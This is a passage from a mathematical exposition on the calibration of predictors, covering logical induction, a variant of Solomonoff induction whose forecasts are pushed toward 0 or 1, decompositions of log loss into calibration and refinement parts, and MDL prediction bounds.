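The method can also include tests that use the earlier bits, which would help it learn a pattern such as 010101…, but it cannot include every computable test. Whatever computable collection of tests the forecaster uses, it fails the test that selects the 0s of its reversing sequence or the test that selects the 1s.

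### Logical induction

Another way around Putnam's argument is to limit how much computing time the tests can use. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) does this for probabilities of mathematical statements, such as "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". A person who knows the definition of π may still be uncertain about this digit because calculating it takes time. The paper's algorithm assigns probabilities to all statements in a formal language and revises them each day as it proves more theorems.

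We can think of each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. Traders buy and sell these tickets using strategies computable in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps on day n is at most a fixed power of n. A logical inductor is any process that sets prices so that no such trader can earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a program that satisfies this condition.

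Calibration follows because a trader can profit from a persistent error. Suppose the market behaved like the two-coin mixture and kept pricing tickets at 90 cents for statements that turned out to be true only half the time. A trader who sold them would earn an average of 40 cents per ticket. The market's prices must move to stop this profit from growing without limit.

The calibration theorem concerns a list of statements that a program can generate quickly, each of which a proof can eventually settle. It compares the price of the nth statement on day n with whether the statement is true. To check prices between, say, 0.79 and 0.81, it uses weights that rise continuously from zero at the edges of the range. Suppose the total weight is infinite. If the weighted frequency of true statements converges, its limit is in the range. If the frequency doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily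 close to some value in the range infinitely often.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the second case with groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on statements. Each group has its own very late digit of π, and its statements are all true if that digit is even and all false otherwise. If nobody can predict these digits quickly, 50% is the right probability for every statement. But each group, once complete, makes up about 90% of all the statements so far, so the overall frequency of true statements is at least 90% after a true group and at most 10% after a false one. Many forecasts share one outcome, as with the forecasts for days whose numbers are powers of two.

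A further theorem removes this exception when there is enough feedback. If the selected statements are far enough apart that the truth of each can be determined before the market prices the next, the average gap between price and truth tends to zero. The selection may depend continuously on past and present prices, but it must be computable in polynomial time.

A logical inductor is computable, so Putnam's argument still applies. Some statements are each true exactly when their own price on the relevant day is below 50 cents, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of such statements approach 50 cents. A test with a sharp cutoff at one half would show a large error, as it does for M on its reversing sequence, but traders cannot use sharp cutoffs because their strategies must change continuously with the prices. A rule that selected only the true statements in advance would have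 to run the inductor itself, which the traders do not have enough time to do.

Unlike M, a logical inductor achieves its calibration with a computable algorithm, including on questions it has not had time to calculate. M does not need such forecasts for a computable list of answers, since it eventually becomes nearly certain of each one, but this requires unlimited computing time. M also has an explicit bound on its total error in any computable environment, whereas the theorems for logical inductors mostly describe behavior in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical and its convergence bounds poor. They prove that the inductor's limiting probabilities dominate M, but it would reach those probabilities only after running forever.

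Abram Demski uses logical induction to argue that Bayesian updating is an incomplete account of rational belief. If events that a person rates at 80% happen 90% of the time, someone who buys tickets for 85 cents that pay $1 if such an event happens will make 5 cents per ticket on average. Bayes' rule does not by itself correct this kind of error. A Bayesian who considers only coins with biases 1/3 and 2/3 will never stop changing their mind if the coin is fair. A logical inductor must correct such persistent errors, even if no hypothesis explains them, because otherwise some trader would exploit them. Demski did not know whether Solomonoff induction has a comparable property.

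One reader objected that the conclusion comes from logical induction, not from giving up Bayes' rule. Demski had presented his view as a generalisation of Bayesianism that allows more ways of changing one's mind, but this freedom alone cannot guarantee calibration. The guarantee comes from requiring that certain traders not profit, and the reader suspected that this requirement seemed reasonable only because an algorithm satisfies it. Demski accepted that "generalisation" was not quite the right word, but replied that the requirement had come first and that it explains why the algorithm has so many desirable properties at once.

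The objection is right about where the guarantee comes from. M uses only Bayesian updating and is calibrated in every computable environment, so Bayes' rule does not prevent calibration when the hypotheses include the true one. Demski's argument is stronger when they do not, as is usual for any predictor that has to run on a computer. But his definition of calibration is too strict. It requires that for every range of forecasts, such as 79% to 81%, the observed frequency eventually stays within the range. Because this test is sharp, M fails it on its reversing sequence, and logical inductors fail it on theirs.

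## A variant with its forecasts pushed toward 0 or 1

It is easy to build a persistent error of this kind into Solomonoff induction itself. The pushed predictor takes normalised M's forecast p and announces

F(p) = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

instead, where a is a fixed number greater than 1. This raises the odds, p/(1 − p), to the power a. Most of the examples here use a = 2, which turns odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1 and so a forecast of 0.75 into 0.9. Forecasts of 0, 1/2 and 1 do not change, and every other forecast moves toward 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The pushed probabilities for the two bits still add up to one, because F(1 − p) = 1 − F(p).

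Pushing M's forecasts toward 0 or 1 has some appeal because M is slightly underconfident in the long run on every sequence that a program prints. No published work appears to analyse the resulting predictor, so we have to derive its behaviour from the theorems about M.

### A coin with bias 0.7

If the data come from a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.7, M's forecasts approach 0.7 with probability one. F is continuous, so the pushed forecasts approach F(0.7) = 0.49/0.58, or about 0.845. But only 70% of the flips are 1s, so the pushed forecasts remain about 0.145 too high. A smooth test detects this gap as easily as a sharp one, because the gap does not depend on tiny differences between forecasts.

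The extra log loss per flip is, on average, the relative entropy between the true probability of 0.7 and the forecast of 0.845, which is 0.066 in natural-log units, or 0.095 bits. Over 10,000 flips, the pushed predictor loses about 950 bits more than a forecaster who knows the coin's bias. M's expected excess is at most K(μ) bits plus a constant, however long the sequence. Even if K(μ) were as high as 100, the pushed predictor's excess would pass 100 bits after about 1,050 flips.

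For a coin with any bias θ, the extra log loss per flip tends to

(a − 1) H(θ) + ln(θ^a + (1 − θ)^a),

where H(θ) is the coin's entropy, the average log loss of a forecaster who knows θ. With a = 2, this gives:

| Bias | Pushed forecast | Gap | Extra bits per flip | Extra bits over 10,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.692 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 275 |
| 0.7 | 0.845 | 0.145 | 0.095 | 954 |
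| 0.8 | 0.941 | 0.141 | 0.166 | 1,655 |
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.088 | 0.183 | 1,827 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.010 | 0.052 | 519 |

The gap is widest for a bias of about 0.74, but the extra log loss keeps rising until the bias is about 0.87. Log loss is much higher for a failed forecast of 99% than for a failed forecast of 85%, so the same gap adds more log loss when the forecast is near 0 or 1.

The push can help while M is still learning about the 0.7 coin. If M's forecast is 0.6, for example, the pushed forecast is 0.692, which is much closer to the true probability. The push lowers the expected log loss for this coin when M's forecast is between 0.5 and about 0.64, and raises it when the forecast is higher.

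With a = 2, the pushed predictor does no worse in the long run on any coin than a predictor that always forecasts one half. With a larger exponent, it can do worse. For example, if a = 3 and the coin's bias is 0.6, the pushed forecast is 0.771 and the average log loss is 0.746, compared with 0.693 for the constant forecast.

### Fair coins, printed sequences and patterns

On a fair coin, M's forecasts approach one half, and so do the pushed forecasts. The push at most doubles the distance between M's forecast and one half, so the sum of the pushed forecasts' squared errors is at most four times M's sum, which is finite. The pushed predictor is therefore calibrated on a fair coin, although its forecasts take somewhat longer to approach one half.

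The push improves the later forecasts on a sequence that a program prints. If M gives the wrong bit a small probability ε, the pushed predictor gives it about ε². For example, a forecast of 0.99 for the correct bit becomes about 0.9999.

Pushing forecasts toward 0 or 1 can make an unbounded total loss bounded, as it does for Laplace's rule on the sequence 111…. After n ones, the rule assigns probability 1/(n + 2) to a 0, and its total log loss is ln(n + 1), which grows without limit. Pushing the rule's forecasts reduces the probability of a 0 to 1/((n + 1)² + 1), and the total log loss then never exceeds about 1.30. M's total loss on this sequence is already finite, so M can improve less.

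The push makes M's early mistakes worse. When M gives the correct bit a probability of only 0.1, the pushed predictor gives it 0.012, and the log loss on that bit rises from 2.30 to 4.41. On any sequence, the pushed predictor's total log loss is at most twice M's. For a sequence with a 100-bit program, the upper bound on total log loss therefore rises from about 69 to about 139, even though the pushed forecasts are better from some point on.

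The push also helps on the predictable bits of a partly patterned sequence. The sum of M's errors on those bits can be infinite, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that the sum of their squares is finite. The push turns an error of ε into one of at most 2ε², so the pushed predictor's total error on those bits is finite.

In all these cases, the true probabilities of the bits are 0, 1/2 or 1. In any other computable environment, the pushed forecasts still converge to the truth if the distance from the true probability to the nearest of these three values tends to 0. They are miscalibrated if infinitely many true probabilities stay at least some fixed distance from all three. For example, suppose M's forecast falls between 0.6 and 0.9 infinitely often. The push raises each of those forecasts by at least 0.087. M is calibrated on this selection, so the pushed forecasts are too high by at least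 that much on average in the long run.

An average over all the bits can hide the error. If the true probability alternates between 0.7 and 0.3, the pushed forecasts alternate between about 0.845 and 0.155. Their average is one half, which matches the overall frequency of 1s. A calibration table with separate rows for high and low forecasts shows the error, because the frequencies of 1s in those rows are 0.7 and 0.3.

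### Guesses and bets

F(p) is above one half exactly when p is, so guessing the likelier bit gives the same guesses with the pushed forecasts as with M's. Hutter's bound on the number of wrong guesses therefore applies equally to both predictors.

Leike gives a published example of the same effect. A source produces 1s with probability 1/3, and a predictor always forecasts 1/4. Both probabilities favor guessing 0 every time, so using the predictor leads to as many mistakes as knowing the source, even though the forecasts never approach the true probability. Leike's predictor is the true forecast pushed toward 0, because raising the true odds of 1:2 to the power 1.585 gives odds of 1:3.

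Whether a bet looks favorable depends on the size of the forecast. Suppose a contract costs 0.80 and pays 1 if the 0.7 coin lands 1. Someone who trusts the pushed forecast of 0.845 buys it and expects to gain 0.045, but loses 0.10 on average. Someone who trusts M's forecast of about 0.7 would sell the contract rather than buy it. At a price just below 0.845, the buyer's average loss is almost 0.145, the gap between the pushed forecast and the frequency.

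In *Practical foundations for probability*, Höltgen (2024) describes someone who decides each day whether to take an umbrella. This person loses 1 unit of comfort by carrying one on a dry day and 3 by being without one in the rain, so the umbrella is worth taking when the chance of rain is above 25%. Höltgen shows that if the forecasts are calibrated at each value, the person can correctly predict the total loss from following this rule, and no other cutoff would reduce it.

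Now suppose it rains with probability 0.3 each day. The pushed forecast is about 0.155, so the person leaves the umbrella at home and expects an average loss of 0.47 a day. The actual average loss is 0.90 a day. Taking the umbrella every day would have reduced it to 0.70.

Hutter shows that any choice between two actions of this kind amounts to comparing the forecast with a threshold that depends only on the losses. Applying a 25% threshold to the pushed forecast is the same as applying a 36.6% threshold to M's forecast, so the person makes the wrong choice whenever M's forecast is between 25% and 36.6%. One half is the only threshold strictly between 0 and 1 that the push leaves unchanged. A person who knew about the push could compensate by taking the umbrella whenever the pushed forecast exceeded 10%, since F(0.25) = 0.1.

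In the betting game at even odds, a player with a forecast of q stakes a share 2q − 1 of their money, so the push also makes the bets larger. On the 0.7 coin, a player using M's forecasts stakes about 40% of their money each round, and in the long run the money grows by about 8.6% per round. With a = 2 the player stakes 69% and the growth falls to 1.6%. With a = 3 the player stakes 85%, and the money shrinks by about 13.5% per round until almost nothing is left. All three players bet on the same side every time, and that side wins 70% of the rounds.

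### Two parts of the loss

We can trace these costs to a single source by splitting the total loss into a calibration part and a refinement part, as with the Brier score. For log loss, take all the bits with a forecast of c, and let f be the frequency of 1s among them. Their average log loss is

−f ln c − (1 − f) ln(1 − c) = H(f) + d(f, c),

where d is the relative entropy. The entropy H(f) is the refinement part, and depends only on how the predictor has grouped the bits. The relative entropy d(f, c) is the calibration part. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) lists this split beside the corresponding one for the Brier score, where the squared distance between forecast and frequency takes the place of relative entropy.

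Such a split exists for every proper scoring rule, meaning any penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability. *Classifier Calibration* credits the general result to Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg (1983). *Proper Calibeating* extends it to decisions. When someone chooses the action that looks best according to the forecast, the resulting loss is a proper scoring rule. The calibration part of that loss equals the person's regret, which is how much lower their average loss would have been if they had acted on the observed frequency in each group instead of the forecast.

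For the example with rain on 30% of days and a pushed forecast of 15.5%, the split is as follows:

| Penalty | Refinement part | Calibration part | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.210 | 0.021 | 0.231 |
| Log loss | 0.611 | 0.066 | 0.677 |
| Cost in the umbrella problem | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

A forecaster who knew the true probability would have the same refinement part in each row and a calibration part of zero. M approaches these values in the long run. Pushing the forecasts toward 0 or 1 adds only the calibration part.

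The harm a given gap can do depends on the penalty. *Proper Calibeating* proves that, for any bounded proper scoring rule, the calibration part is at most a constant times the square root of the calibration score for squared error. So small gaps cannot produce a large regret in any decision with bounded stakes. Log loss is unbounded, and its calibration part can be much larger. As a increases, the pushed forecast for the 0.7 coin approaches 1. The squared gap never exceeds 0.09, and the average loss on a contract never exceeds 0.30, but the extra log loss grows without limit, by about 0.25 per flip for each additional unit of a.

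### Undoing the push

Foster and Hart describe a forecast as sorting the bits into bins and labeling each bin. Pushing the forecasts toward 0 or 1 changes only the labels. Two bits with different forecasts from M still have different forecasts afterwards, in the same order, so the refinement score stays the same when each forecast value has its own bin.

The table can look worse with wider bins. With ten equal-width bins, for example, the push puts all of M's forecasts above 0.75 in the top bin, so the table no longer separates bits with true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.95. Applying the same push to the bin boundaries restores the separation.

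Because F is one-to-one, anyone who knows a can recover M's forecasts exactly. The inverse is the same formula with exponent 1/a. For a = 2, it takes the square root of the odds, which turns a pushed forecast of 0.845 back into 0.7.

Someone who does not know how the forecasts were made can correct them using past forecasts and outcomes. Foster and Hart's method replaces each forecast with the frequency of 1s after earlier forecasts of the same value. For example, if the forecast is 70% and a 1 followed 40% of the earlier 70% forecasts, the new forecast is 40%. Foster and Hart prove that in the long run the Brier score of the new forecasts is no higher than the refinement score of the old ones, whatever the data. The new forecasts need not be calibrated on every sequence, but the correction removes the original calibration error from the score without losing the information in the original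 forecasts.

M's forecasts rarely repeat, so a user would have to group the pushed forecasts into narrow bins. On the 0.7 coin, they all fall into one bin once they have settled near 0.845. Suppose they are in that bin from the start and the user's first forecast is one half. Over 10,000 flips, the expected sum of squared differences from the true probability is about 210 for the pushed forecasts and about 2.1 for the corrected ones. Nearly all of the 2.1 comes from random variation in the observed frequency.

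### A coherent prior without dominance

The pushed forecasts obey the laws of probability. Multiplying the pushed probabilities of successive bits gives a probability Q(x) for every finite string x, and Q is an ordinary probability measure over infinite sequences. Its conditional probabilities are the pushed forecasts, so someone who starts with Q as a prior and updates by Bayes' rule will announce those forecasts. By Dawid's theorem, this person assigns probability 1 to being calibrated.

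That certainty is misplaced on the 0.7 coin. The person expected about 8,450 ones in 10,000 flips and gave a probability below 10^(−280) to a count as low as the actual one, about 7,000. After seeing these flips, the person still forecasts about 0.845 for the next one. This situation troubled Dawid, and more data does not change it.

Q lacks dominance, the property that the convergence theorem for M depends on. On a typical run of the 0.7 coin, the probability Q gives to the first n flips is about 2^(−0.095n) times their true probability. This ratio is about 2^(−954) after 10,000 flips and keeps shrinking toward 0, so Q's probability eventually falls below any fixed positive fraction of the true probability.

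The average difference between the bits and the pushed forecasts tends to zero with probability one under Q, but to −0.145 with probability one under the coin. Q therefore gives probability zero to an event that has probability one under the coin, so the absolute continuity that Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires also fails.

It is easier to see what such a prior expects if we push Laplace's rule instead of M. After r ones and z zeros, the pushed rule gives a 1 the probability

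(r + 1)² / ((r + 1)² + (z + 1)²).

An early lead for one bit makes that bit more likely, and the push makes the advantage grow. Two independent clocks that ring at random times, one for 1s and one for 0s, can model this process. The wait between a clock's previous ring and its kth ring is exponentially distributed with mean 1/k². The order in which the two clocks ring then has exactly the probabilities of the pushed rule. The expected total wait for infinitely many rings of one clock is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, so each clock finishes all its rings in a finite time. With probability one, one clock finishes first, when the other has rung only finitely many times, so from some point on every bit in the sequence is the same.

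A person with this prior is therefore certain, before seeing any data, that the sequence will eventually repeat the same bit forever. This belief is coherent, and the person would be calibrated if it were true, but on the 0.7 coin they are permanently overconfident.

Giving M a small weight fixes this. A mixture with 99.9999% of its weight on Q and one millionth on M dominates every computable environment, with a fraction one millionth of M's, so its forecasts converge. On the 0.7 coin, M starts about 20 bits behind Q. Ignoring the bits M needs to learn the coin, it gains about 0.095 bits per flip on Q and catches up in about 210 flips.

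### A push that fades

The push does harm because it is permanent. Suppose instead that the exponent at the tth bit is a_t, and that a_t approaches 1 over time. The push then moves each forecast by at most (a_t − 1)/4, so the pushed forecasts converge to M's, and therefore to the true probabilities in every computable environment. They pass every selection rule that M passes in those environments, by the same argument as for M.

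For example, the exponent a_t = 1 + 1/√t is 2 at the first bit, 1.1 at the hundredth and 1.01 at the ten-thousandth. If M's forecast is 0.7 throughout, the pushed forecasts at those three bits are 0.845, 0.717 and 0.702. On the 0.7 coin, the total extra log loss over 10,000 flips is about 0.7, compared with 661 for the permanent push.

Forecasts stay calibrated in the long run if the push fades to zero, but the total error stays finite only if the push fades quickly enough. The extra log loss at each flip is roughly proportional to (a_t − 1)², which in this example is 1/t, so the total grows without limit, though only as the logarithm of t. With a_t = 1 + 1/t the sum converges, and the total extra log loss on this coin is about 0.1 over the whole infinite sequence.

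### Pushing the weights

We can also make Solomonoff induction bolder by changing the prior weights of its hypotheses instead of their forecasts. For example, squaring the weights changes the prior weight of each environment μ from 2^(−K(μ)) to 2^(−2K(μ)). This gives simple hypotheses a larger advantage, but every hypothesis still has a positive weight, so dominance holds. For an environment with K(μ) = 100, the upper bound on the expected sum of squared errors doubles from about 34.7 to 69.3, and the forecasts still converge.

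The extreme version predicts using only the hypothesis with the greatest current weight. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, study this method under the name minimum description length, or MDL. After a string x, the chosen hypothesis ν is the one with the largest product of its starting weight and the probability ν(x). This is the same as choosing the shortest two-part description of the data, with one code for the hypothesis and another for x given the hypothesis. Fitting one model with a penalty for complexity, then predicting from that model alone, is a method of this kind.

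In the earlier example with hypotheses A and B, A gives every bit a 0.9 chance of being 1 and has a weight of 0.9 after the first 1. The mixture then forecasts 0.83, the single best hypothesis forecasts 0.9, and the pushed mixture forecasts 0.96. If A is true, the mixture's forecast rises to 0.9 as the data accumulate, while the single-hypothesis forecast is already 0.9. The pushed forecast rises to 0.988 and remains too high.

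Poland and Hutter prove that single-hypothesis forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one if the true environment is among the hypotheses. The predictor is therefore calibrated in the long run, by the same argument as for M. The theorem covers Solomonoff's class of hypotheses and every computable environment. It holds even when the choice of hypothesis never settles, as in one of their examples, where the best hypothesis keeps switching between two candidates forever with probability at least 3/4. Leike cites a stronger result by Hutter, that the best hypothesis's forecasts also merge with the true probabilities for events in the unlimited future.

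MDL has a much weaker error bound than the mixture. If the true environment starts with weight w, the mixture's expected sum of squared errors is at most ln(1/w)/2. For the best-behaved version of MDL, the bound is (1/w + ln(1/w))/2. This version's forecast is computed by finding the best hypothesis separately for each possible next bit, then rescaling the two results to add up to one. With w = 2^(−100), the bound is 34.7 for the mixture and about 6 × 10^29 for this version of MDL.

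Poland and Hutter show by example that a bound of this size is sometimes necessary. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses with equal weights. One predicts 1s forever, and each of the others predicts a permanent switch from 1s to 0s at a different one of the first 999 positions. The data are all 1s. At each of those positions, one hypothesis predicts a 0 and has the same weight as the true one, so this version of MDL forecasts one half all 999 times. Its sum of squared errors is about 250. The mixture uses all the surviving hypotheses, most of which predict another 1. It gives a 0 a probability of only 1/1,000 at the start, and its sum of squared errors is about 0.64.

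A large total error is less serious if it is spread over many forecasts. Poland and Hutter's other example, from the earlier *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, contains only coins. One is fair, and the others have biases of 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, approaching 1/2. With 1,000 biased coins and equal weights, the expected sum of squared errors on the fair coin is at least 11.9 for MDL and at most about 3.5 for the mixture. But MDL's squared error after n tosses falls roughly as 1/n for a very long time, so its forecasts are soon close to 1/2. Poland and Hutter consider this tolerable in practice, unlike the 999 forecasts of 1/2. They leave open how often convergence is fast under Solomonoff's weights.

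The simplest version of MDL, which uses the current best hypothesis's forecast as its own, can have an infinite log loss. Suppose that the only hypotheses are a fair coin and a coin that never lands 1, with equal weights, and that the fair coin is the true one. If the first flip is a 0, the second hypothesis becomes the best one, and the predictor assigns probability zero to a 1. The first 1 therefore causes an infinite log loss, but it also eliminates the false hypothesis, so every later forecast is exactly one half. The pushed predictor never has an infinite loss on a single bit, because normalised M always gives both bits a positive probability.

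For bounded losses, by contrast, MDL forecasts do better than the pushed forecasts. Poland and Hutter prove that if someone acts on MDL forecasts, their average regret per round tends to zero for every loss function with values between 0 and 1. Someone who uses the pushed forecasts in the umbrella problem keeps losing an extra 0.20 a day.
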